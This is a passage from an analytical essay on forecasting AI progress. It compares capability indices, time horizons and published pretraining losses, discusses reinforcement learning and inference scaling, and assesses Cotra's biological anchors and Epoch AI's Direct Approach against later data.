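The index rises in a roughly straight line, while the time horizon grows exponentially. Ho and colleagues found that the original index explains 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The best models' gain of 0.55 units a year on that index corresponds to a 7.6-fold annual increase in time horizon. When the index launched, Epoch AI estimated that a gain of roughly five points on the current scale corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. So the two measures mostly show the same progress in different units, and it isn't obvious which units to use to judge whether progress is steady or explosive.

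Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure can show whether progress is linear or exponential. That would require a scale with equal intervals, on which each extra unit is the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. A test score can show that one student is better at mathematics than another. But scoring six marks rather than four doesn't mean a student is 50 percent better, and the step from three to four may be harder than the step from four to six.

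The assumed S-shaped curve determines how the capability index measures distances between scores. With a slope of one, going from 27 to 50 percent counts as one unit and going from 50 to 88 percent counts as two. A straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent fits the data almost as well as the curve, and both explain between 86 and 87 percent of the variation. Lewis considers the choice between them fairly minor because the broad trend is the same either way. The assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape is more serious. If the shape changes systematically as benchmarks get harder, a straight-line trend in the index could hide an acceleration or a slowdown.

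Hours look like better units, since they have a true zero and eight hours is twice four. Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, distrusts trends in most benchmark scores but considers time horizons one of the more natural measures. Lewis replies that hours measure how long the task is, and that ability need not be proportional to them. The horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to the horizon, this one update would have been a larger advance than all the progress in AI before it.

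Lewis suggests that the horizon may grow exponentially because the time people need grows exponentially with a task's difficulty. A task that is slightly too hard for someone can take them many times as long as one within their ability. The share of METR's tasks that the best models solve has risen in roughly straight lines, with each six percentage points corresponding to one doubling of the horizon. Lewis also suspects that newer tests, which separate models more finely, produced some of the acceleration since 2024 that Epoch AI found in these measures, but calls the evidence far from conclusive.

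Loss has the same problem, even though it is precisely defined. Lewis compares it to reaction time, which is related to human intelligence and easy to measure in seconds, but nobody thinks that halving a person's reaction time makes them twice as intelligent.

I think the best reply is that many forecasts don't need equal intervals. Suppose the best time horizon is 1 hour in one year, 4 hours in the next and 16 in the third. The steps get larger on a scale of hours but are equal on a logarithmic scale. Anyone who continues the pattern expects 64 hours in the fourth year, whichever scale the chart uses. Comparisons in time don't need equal intervals either. If laboratory A is six months behind laboratory B, that is equally true in hours, index points or any other units that keep models in the same order.

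Forecasters still have to choose which pattern to extend beyond the data, and different choices give different dates. They can test their choice by making predictions and waiting to see whether they come true, without first deciding what ability really is. A commenter on the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* says that engineers similarly choose the outcome they need, look for measurements that predict it, and keep checking whether the prediction holds.

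This reply answers Lewis's objection for forecasts of the measures themselves, but the objection applies again when a forecaster treats a threshold, such as a one-month time horizon, as the point at which AI can automate research. Lewis prefers economic indicators such as employment, because a doubling of unemployment matters whatever it implies about AI's abilities. But these indicators tend to lag behind what models can do, and they can be extrapolated just as badly. For example, another commenter calculates that on current trends Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

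A more direct check is to give models the work itself. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's research. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on the capability index.

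## Measured loss and measured ability in models from 2022 to 2026

Laboratories used to treat the losses of their best models as trade secrets, so outsiders could rarely check how ability changed with loss. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the losses of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. Kaplan replied on December 4 with Anthropic's loss curve. Both were arguing about whether laboratories should use loss to limit the pace of AI development, but the figures are just as useful for testing forecasts.

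The published losses are for base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI measured them on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of the training data. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. On average, a model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among that many equally likely tokens. The last column of the table is the inverse of perplexity, which is the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the right token.

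| Base model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.4 | 42% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 | 0.819 | 2.3 | 44% |
| GPT-6.2 | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |

The gain from 40 to 47 percent over more than three years of work applies to every token, so it compounds over a line of code. Reducing the loss by 0.15 per token makes a typical 20-token line about 20 times as probable.

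Most of the improvement in loss came at the end of the period. GPT-5.2 had barely lower loss than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Loss then fell quickly, starting with GPT-5.3. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the series, which show loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left out OpenAI's newest internal model, which has an even lower loss.

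Fitting two lines that meet at a break takes four parameters, and the series has only about a dozen points. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), the later rate is four to ten times the earlier one, depending on how METR fits the trend.

### Whether the break is real

Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi thinks this is possible but doubts it, and notes that OpenAI says the test set is small. Because every model predicts the same text, an unusually easy or hard sample would shift all the losses together and needn't create a break in the curve. But a small sample of one company's code could still favour some models. For example, newer models may have trained on more code that uses the same recent software libraries,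 which would lower their loss on this test more than on other text.

A more specific worry is that OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear whether the published losses correct for that. If the new tokenizer cuts OpenAI's code into pieces that are 5 percent longer, each piece is harder to predict, and GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.86 with the old tokenizer. The loss would then have fallen by 0.13 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, instead of 0.08. An uncorrected switch could have hidden some of the early progress and made the break look sharper than it was. It couldn't explain the fall during 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

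Dividing by bytes instead of tokens removes this problem:

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

If a token averages four bytes, a loss of 0.904 is 0.33 bits per byte. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested that laboratories report bits per byte when their tokenizers differ. Microsoft could compare MAI-2's loss with OpenAI's without converting it, because it used OpenAI's tokenizer and, with permission, OpenAI's test set. MAI-2 scored about the same as the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A second company has therefore reached a loss well below GPT-4.5's on the same text, which is some evidence that the newer scores don't depend only on how OpenAI trains its models.

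### How much compute a fall in loss represents

A forecaster would like to convert these losses back into effective compute. Rearranging the scaling law gives

F₂ / F₁ = ((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/α)

where the subscripts refer to the earlier and later model. The unrounded losses are 0.986 for GPT-3.5 and 0.761 for GPT-6.2. But the equation also requires the scaling exponent α and the irreducible loss E for this particular test set. OpenAI fitted a law of this kind to internal code when it predicted GPT-4's loss, but it didn't publish the constants. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that Pachocki lists the unknown lowest achievable loss among the measure's weaknesses.

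The table gives the increase in effective compute from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 for several possible exponents. The last is the one the original Chinchilla formula implies for web text.

| Irreducible loss | Exponent 0.05 | Exponent 0.10 | Exponent 0.155 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180-fold | 13-fold | 5-fold |
| 0.5 | 250,000-fold | 500-fold | 55-fold |
| 0.6 | 39 million-fold | 6,300-fold | 280-fold |

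Even with no irreducible loss, doubling the exponent cuts the estimated growth from 180-fold to 13-fold. Adding an irreducible loss of 0.6 then raises it to 6,300-fold. The usual estimate of tenfold annual growth would give about 10,000-fold over the roughly four years between the two models, which is within the table's range. Someone who already believed in either tenfold or twofold annual growth could find constants that fit.

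The change of pace in 2026 is easier to interpret. If effective compute grows at a constant rate g, then

yearly fall in loss = α × g × (L − E)

As loss approaches the floor, L − E shrinks, so the yearly fall in loss should shrink too. OpenAI's yearly fall grew instead, which requires faster growth in effective compute if the exponent and floor are constant. L − E is the same just before and just after the break, so a sevenfold change in slope means a sevenfold change in g.

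If the exponent is 0.10, the floor is 0.5 and the loss at the break was about 0.9, effective compute grew 1.7-fold a year before February 2026 and about 49-fold a year afterwards. Forecasters usually assume tenfold growth a year, so with these constants, OpenAI's base models fell well behind the trend for several years and then began to catch up very quickly.

### Why loss fell faster in 2026

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to AI automating its own development, according to a footnote described in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI's latest models benefited from substantial AI contributions to their design.

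Interviews with OpenAI's staff suggest that automation played a limited role. iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas. Pretraining researchers, whose work determines the loss, had developed some solutions with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one said that the agent had suggested important ideas. AI might also have sped up testing and implementing human ideas, which would not show up in a count of who had the ideas.

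In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that public information explains most of the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. OpenAI could therefore have fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated ideas and then used its spare capacity for one or two larger runs. gw isn't certain of this, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

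The numbers fit this account fairly well. Growth of 49-fold a year for six months is only a sevenfold increase, which a backlog could plausibly supply. The whole fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 averages about 0.06 a year.

After releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI returned to smaller base models with higher losses, which also suggests that the flat stretch was partly a choice. The series therefore reflects both progress in pretraining and decisions about how large a model was worth running for customers, so it doesn't measure the lowest loss OpenAI could have reached in each year.

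Anthropic's loss curve would be a good check, since a backlog at OpenAI shouldn't affect it. According to Techkoll, METR's researchers think that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the change is less clear. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so the levels and slopes aren't directly comparable. A faster fall at both companies would suggest a cause besides OpenAI's backlog, perhaps AI assistance or a shared increase in computing capacity.

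### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. His objection is that it misses what happens next. To demonstrate this, he compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures:

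| Model | Loss of the base model | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three have practically the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. If five points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, as Epoch AI estimated, o3 could handle tasks about 20 times as long. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. If the models share a base, that would explain why their losses are so close. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* explains that most of OpenAI's models are modifications of one another, and that the company made its reasoning models by training existing base models further.

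GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but only the third-highest score, 12 points below o3. GPT-4.5 wasn't a reasoning model, so its natural comparison is with GPT-4o, and it scores 10 points higher than that model. These differences are what one would expect if lower loss improves ability but reinforcement learning improves it more.

Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.6 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining losses, but their AECI scores were 130, 133 and 140. Anthropic released the first in June 2024 and the last in February 2025, so the score rose at about 15 points a year.

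GPT-4.5 scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, with a loss 0.028 lower. At that rate, the reduction of 0.141 from o3 to GPT-6.2 would add about 50 points, before counting any improvement in post-training. Yet index scores rose by 14 to 16 points a year, which is only 20 to 25 points over the period. One pair of models is poor evidence for how many points a given reduction in loss adds, and GPT-4.5 probably differed from GPT-4o in more than its loss. Reinforcement learning may also have already given o3 part of what better pretraining adds.

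### How reinforcement learning and extra thinking raise scores

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions or code with tests. Training then makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way learn to write out long reasoning, identify mistakes and try other approaches, which helps most on tasks with many steps. These behaviors contribute little to predicting the next token of ordinary code, and OpenAI measures loss before this stage.

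Inference compute raises scores by letting a model reason for longer or try several times. If a model solves a problem in 5 percent of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 40 percent in ten attempts and 99.4 percent in a hundred. This gain requires only more compute when a program can recognize the correct answer, as with a computer-checked proof, but most of it is lost when nobody can tell which answer is right.

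Both inputs have scaling curves, though forecasters know much less about them than about pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 hours of GPU time to study how the pass rate on held-out problems depends on reinforcement-learning compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

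R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the compute spent, M is the compute that produces half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. If R₀ is 20 percent, A is 60 percent and B is 1, the pass rate is 24 percent at a tenth of M, 40 percent at M, 56 percent at ten times M and just under 60 percent at a hundred times M. Most of the gain comes in the hundredfold range between a tenth of M and ten times M, and more of the same training adds very little after that.

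Khatri and colleagues predicted the rest of a run from its early part, and the prediction held in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. They also found that some changes to the training method raise the ceiling, while many others only affect how quickly a model approaches it. A larger base model had a higher ceiling. So the curve describes the performance one method can achieve with one base model on one kind of problem, and developers can move to a new curve by improving any of the three.

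Ord reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), using OpenAI's published charts of o1's accuracy on a mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent, so going from 20 to 80 percent would take something like a 10,000-fold increase. Ord estimated that reinforcement learning compute would have to grow about a millionfold to match the benefit of a hundredfold increase in pretraining.

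Developers can afford such increases only while reinforcement learning is a small part of total training compute. If it uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total training cost by 9 percent. If it uses as much as pretraining, the same increase makes the total cost 5.5 times as large. Reinforcement learning moved from the first case towards the second between 2024 and 2026, so its compute could grow faster in those years than developers can sustain.

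Ord's estimate comes from early charts of a single model, and better methods since then may have made each unit of reinforcement learning more effective. But his argument about the one-off increase doesn't depend on the exact slope. A forecaster who extrapolates progress since 2024 is partly extrapolating the rapid growth of an input that started near zero.

### What the extra compute costs

More pretraining adds a one-time cost, while longer reasoning adds to the cost of every use. At the same price per token, an answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning costs 20 times as much as a 500-token answer, and an agent working for hours may produce millions of tokens.

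iXBT reports how much AI agents cost inside OpenAI. At the prices it charges customers, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, up from $1,500 in September. The heaviest-using tenth of employees ran up about $23,000 a day. The work that agents did per researcher rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days each day, because researchers had begun to run several agents at once. By mid-October, more than two-thirds were running at least four. If the median spending and the 5.7 days describe the same typical researcher, an hour of an agent's work costs about $53.

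That is close to the $50 an hour that METR pays people to attempt its tasks, although an agent may get more or less done in an hour than a person. Ord has observed that the hourly costs of other models were also approaching those of people. OpenAI's researchers apparently consider the expense worthwhile. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40 percent of their team, or 30 percent of its compute, to keep the agents for three months.

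The cost of any particular ability falls quickly, though. If an AI system can do a task at 100 times the human cost, the five- to tenfold yearly price drop in *The Price of Progress* would make it as cheap as a person within two to three years. Users will probably have moved on to harder tasks and longer reasoning by then, so their total spending can rise even as the price of each older ability falls. A forecast of when AI can do a task may therefore be a few years earlier than a forecast of when it will cost companies less than hiring someone.

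### The acceleration in measured ability

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the capability index has risen at a steady 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At five points per doubling of the time horizon, task length grows sevenfold a year at the first rate and 2.3-fold at the second.

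Epoch AI dates the break in the trend to April 2024, five months before o1-preview was released, so reasoning models can't have caused a change on exactly that date. But the spacing and noise of the scores limit how precisely a fit can date the break. Epoch AI also looked for an acceleration in METR's time horizon and in a composite of mathematics benchmarks. Both measure skills whose answers a program can check, the kind of skills that reinforcement learning improves most easily.

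According to nostalgebraist, the industry-wide break came from a change at one company, OpenAI. Its models began improving faster and overtook everyone else's, so for a while the record scores were almost the same as OpenAI's scores. The trend for the whole field therefore does not show that Anthropic's speedup came later.

Over this period, loss and ability mostly sped up at different times. OpenAI's loss barely changed in 2024 and 2025, while the index rose faster. In 2026 its loss fell about seven times as fast, without a matching acceleration in the index. According to iXBT, OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17 percent faster than Epoch AI's figure of 14. Anthropic's scores have accelerated more, rising roughly 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 according to the METR assessment that thezvi discusses, although the change in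 its loss is less clear than OpenAI's.

Three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation on December 5, in a research note that METR had reviewed less thoroughly than its reports. As Techkoll summarizes it, they expected a break in the index because a base model's loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's own had one. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, and that the balance between this ability and low loss has varied across OpenAI's models over time. Neither index limits how much a model can write, so better use of tokens can raise scores when loss is flat. A later improvement in loss might then coincide with slower gains in the use of tokens, keeping scores close to their old trend.

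This hypothesis is reasonable, but it is flexible enough to fit almost any pair of curves. It would be more convincing if researchers tested each model with several fixed limits on output length. If the hypothesis is right, scores on very short answers should follow loss closely, including the break in 2026, while scores on answers of unlimited length should not.

According to OpenAI's records, its coding agents also improved rapidly at real research work in 2026, at a pace that looks more like the index than the loss curve. In March, they completed 23 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and by the autumn, 46 percent. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Applying METR's formula to the middle of each range gives a 50 percent time horizon of roughly 55 minutes in March and two hours and 20 minutes in the autumn, or a doubling every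 five or six months.

The calculation is rough, and OpenAI warns that employees may have changed which tasks they delegated as the models improved. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs and 72 percent when answering technical questions, but only 29 percent when building environments to train and test models, which is central to reinforcement learning, and 25 percent when writing code for running and serving models.

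### The case for loss as the underlying measure

Pachocki knows that reasoning raises ability without lowering loss, but still considers pretraining the more important stage. OpenAI says that pretraining creates a model's abilities and that later techniques, such as reinforcement learning, draw them out. On this view, the GPT-4o comparison shows how much ability was already latent at a loss of 0.904. GPT-4 could use written reasoning productively at a loss of 0.91, which led OpenAI to train reasoning models.

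Models gained new kinds of ability as their loss fell. GPT-3.5, with a loss of 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. In models with a loss below 0.8, OpenAI saw what Pachocki calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. The company had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and groundbreaking results began when it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76. If reinforcement learning alone were enough to produce such results, they might have come earlier, from heavily trained models with higher losses.

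Other evidence supports part of this argument. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger base model has a higher ceiling, which suggests that pretraining limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. According to IT之家, Kaplan acknowledges that stronger pretrained models can do more reasoning without writing it down. A stronger model may therefore need only one prediction for a step that a weaker model has to write out, with a chance of error at every token. GPT-4.5's advantage over GPT-4o shows that lower loss can raise index scores without large-scale reasoning training.

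The 0.76 model differed from its predecessors in more than its loss. As thezvi objects, nearly everything about these models improves over time, so an ability that appears with a lower loss may not have been caused by it. OpenAI could isolate the effect of lower loss by giving an old base model and a new one the same reinforcement learning and the same limits on reasoning, then testing both on the same open problems. Neither OpenAI's series nor Kaplan's comparison includes such a pair.

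Even if loss is the main cause, forecasters can't use it to predict which abilities will appear. Pachocki admits that nobody knew beforehand that conversation would emerge at a loss near 0.99 or research mathematics near 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities at about 0.68 to 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be, and OpenAI may not yet be testing for them. The date is also uncertain. From GPT-6.2's level, loss would reach 0.70 in about five months at the rate METR measured after February 2026, in a year at the average rate since GPT-3.5, and in almost three years at the rate before the break.

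## Published forecasts compared with what happened

Nobody can yet check a forecast that AI will transform the world by 2029 or 2052, and Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. But the best-known compute-based forecasts also assumed growth rates for hardware, spending and algorithms, and several years of data now exist on each. These inputs need to be scored separately from the dates, because a forecaster can get the date right with bad inputs or wrong with mostly good ones.

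### Cotra's biological anchors

According to the essay *Biological Anchors*, the foundation Open Philanthropy asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra in 2020 when human-level AI would arrive. In her draft report, "Forecasting TAI with biological anchors", she examined when a developer could afford to train a transformative model, one with effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

Nobody knew how much compute that would take, so Cotra used the human brain as a guide. In its visual summary of the report, Epoch AI describes six estimates, which Cotra called anchors. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor is all the computation that nervous systems have performed since the first neurons evolved, assuming about 10²¹ ancestors alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode worm.

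The other four anchors assume that a transformative model needs about as many FLOP per second of experience as a brain does. Cotra then used scaling laws to estimate how much experience the model needs. That amount depends on the horizon length, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. A model that predicts words gets useful feedback within a second, but one learning to manage a research project might wait months. Three neural-network anchors cover horizons of one second to 17 minutes, 17 minutes to 12 days, and 12 days to 32 years. The genome anchor assumes the model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

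Cotra's model starts in 2025 with a $1 billion training run at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, or 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total. After that, computation per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, and spending doubles every two years until it reaches 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP. Algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years. If it doubles every 2.5 years, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year before spending reaches its cap.

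The table's last two columns show when effective compute would reach each anchor's median at that rate and at the 10.7-fold rate that a later retrospective took from Epoch AI's data. Both columns start from Cotra's 2025 run and leave out the cap on spending, so their later dates are somewhat too early.

| Anchor | Median requirement (2020 algorithms) | Weight | Date at 2.5-fold a year | Date at 10.7-fold a year |
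|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% | 2027 | 2026 |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² FLOP | 15% | 2037 | 2030 |
| Genome | 10³³ FLOP | 10% | 2040 | 2031 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% | 2044 | 2032 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ FLOP | 20% | 2050 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% | 2060 | 2038 |

Cotra reserved the remaining 10 percent for the possibility that every anchor was far too low. The combined forecast had a median of 2052, with about an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030 and 78 percent before 2100.

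### How Cotra's inputs fared

Cotra's assumption that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 was close to what later estimates imply. GPT-4's training used about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar if it cost $100 million, and Epoch AI put the figure for large training runs in 2023 at 4 × 10¹⁷. Two years of growth at 40 percent a year would raise those figures to between 4 and 8 × 10¹⁷ in 2025.

Her spending estimate for 2025 was also reasonable. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $480 million at GPT-4's price per FLOP, roughly half of what she assumed. Other forecasters did much worse on spending. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares her numbers with forecasts from a 2022 tournament. The tournament's superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier contests, expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but GPT-4 had already cost about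 three times that. Their median hardware forecast, 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, was much better.

Cotra expected spending growth to slow to 1.4-fold a year after 2025, and there is no sign of that yet. Her large error was about how fast algorithms would improve. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, she assumed 30 percent a year when the true figure was about 200 percent. Over five years, the assumed rate compounds to about a fourfold gain and the true rate to about a 240-fold gain.

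Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time for image recognition. She then lengthened the doubling time, reasoning that researchers can directly improve results on a narrow benchmark but not the performance of a transformative model that doesn't exist yet. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main component of her forecasting model.

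Using the 16-month figure unchanged would have moved the medium-horizon date only from 2044 to 2039. Tripling algorithmic efficiency every year, with her other inputs unchanged, would have moved it to 2032. The retrospective attributes the gap to slower progress on tasks that are already easy, as Hernandez and Brown had suggested.

According to the retrospective, Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. Her rates for the years after 2025 multiply to only 2.5-fold a year, but she expected much faster growth before then. She forecast that training compute would rise from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020 to 4 × 10²⁶ in 2025, which is fourfold growth each year and close to the trend that Epoch AI later measured. If Kaplan's disclosure about Anthropic is typical of the industry, her forecast for 2025 was too high for most leading models.

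### Revisions and retrospectives

In 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent. The most important reason was that she now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could quickly automate the rest. She had previously pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote scientist does. She also decided that her starting value for computation per dollar had been almost ten times too low. Correcting it raised her figure for 2025 to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, which now looks five to nine times too high. The correction therefore made this input less accurate, although her overall date moved closer to today's estimates.

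In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version of the model in which AI speeds up its own development. According to the retrospective, this change moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's model with Epoch AI's growth rates and got a date of about 2030.

Crox made two changes to the forecast. Faster growth alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from cutting the compute required from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, based on a rough estimate that AI systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. Much of the agreement with current forecasts therefore depends on the lower compute requirement, which nobody has tested. The retrospective nevertheless treats that agreement as evidence that correcting the growth rates fixes the forecast.

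Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, criticized Cotra in 2022 for giving the compute requirement a very wide distribution but using single values for how fast prices fell and algorithms improved. The retrospective endorses this criticism. Her 8 percent chance before 2030 therefore left out most of the uncertainty in the inputs that turned out to matter. Cotra had expected the model to make early dates look too likely, because it left out obstacles such as regulation. The writer nostalgebraist complained that such an elaborate model depended on one or two numbers. He mainly objected to the assumption that Moore's law would continue, which has held up so far, but he also pointed to the weak evidence on algorithms.

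### Whether the biological end point means anything

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, rejected the method itself. He argued that the amount of computation a brain uses reflects how evolution solved a problem with neurons, and that an engineer using a different method might need far more or far less. On this view, neither the individual anchors nor their average contains information about when AI will arrive.

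*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* points out that Cotra's distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and questions whether her arguments should reduce anyone's uncertainty by much. The width of the distribution gives this criticism some support, since a person with no theory of intelligence might have given a similar range.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms but argued in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method can still give a rough latest date. If training an enormous model by brute force would work, that date is the year in which someone can afford to do it, since a cleverer method would only make it earlier. This answers the objection that engineers may need less computation than evolution did, but not the objection that they may need more.

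The retrospective responds that the extreme anchors hardly mattered, because they roughly cancel and keeping only the brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast. It acknowledges that this could be luck. Cancellation is also a poor defence of the method, because an estimate based on nematodes doesn't become informative when an equally doubtful estimate offsets it.

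Cotra's lifetime anchor can now be tested. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026, using algorithms that have improved threefold a year since 2020, has an effective compute of about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP in Cotra's units. That is seven times the anchor's median, and no change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution has followed. With Gundlach and colleagues' slower rate of 2.1-fold a year, effective compute has only just reached the anchor. Cotra gave the anchor a weight of 5 percent because she thought it was too low, and the result favours her judgement over the raw biological number. Effective compute is still below the anchors to which she gave most of the weight.

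Faster growth also makes the dispute less important. The short- and long-horizon anchors are five orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes 13 years to cross at 2.5-fold growth a year and about five years at 10.7-fold.

Yudkowsky also argued that if deep learning would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better approach sooner, so timelines should be shorter than Cotra's. He now looks right that they should have been shorter. According to the retrospective, however, the reason was faster progress within the existing paradigm, not a new one. Some critics of the retrospective count reasoning models as the kind of change he had in mind, because they changed what additional compute could achieve.

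### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

*Timelines to Transformative AI* groups Epoch AI's 2023 model, the Direct Approach, with Cotra's because both assume that scaling up current methods will eventually produce transformative AI. The main difference is that the Direct Approach estimates the compute needed from a scaling law instead of from the brain.

In this method, a hypothetical judge reads a text and has to decide whether a model or a human expert wrote it. If the judge can tell after reading very little, the model imitates the expert poorly. If even a whole scientific paper isn't enough to tell, the model can produce text that passes for scientific work, which Epoch AI considers a strong candidate for a transformative ability.

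Reducible loss provides the link to compute. Suppose the irreducible loss is what a perfect predictor of human text would achieve. An ideal judge compares the probability that human writers would produce each token with the probability that the model would. For human text, the logarithms of those probabilities differ on average by L − E, the model's reducible loss, so evidence builds up at that rate:

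tokens an ideal judge needs ≈ ln(odds required) / (L − E)

Real judges are slower than ideal ones, so the method multiplies the result by a slowdown factor. Epoch AI chose a median slowdown factor of 53 after an internal poll. The poll also covered how long a text a transformative model would have to produce while fooling a human expert, and gave an 80 percent range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. A typical scientific paper has about 5,600 tokens.

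The logarithmic midpoint of that range is about 21,000 tokens. Dividing by 53 gives roughly 400 tokens for an ideal judge. If the judge must reach odds of nine to one, the required evidence is ln 9, or about 2.2, so the model's reducible loss must be 2.2 / 400, or about 0.0055. Chinchilla's reducible loss was 0.227, about 40 times higher. The original Chinchilla formula implies that reaching 0.0055 with Chinchilla's algorithms would take about 10³⁴ FLOP, surprisingly close to Cotra's medium-horizon anchor.

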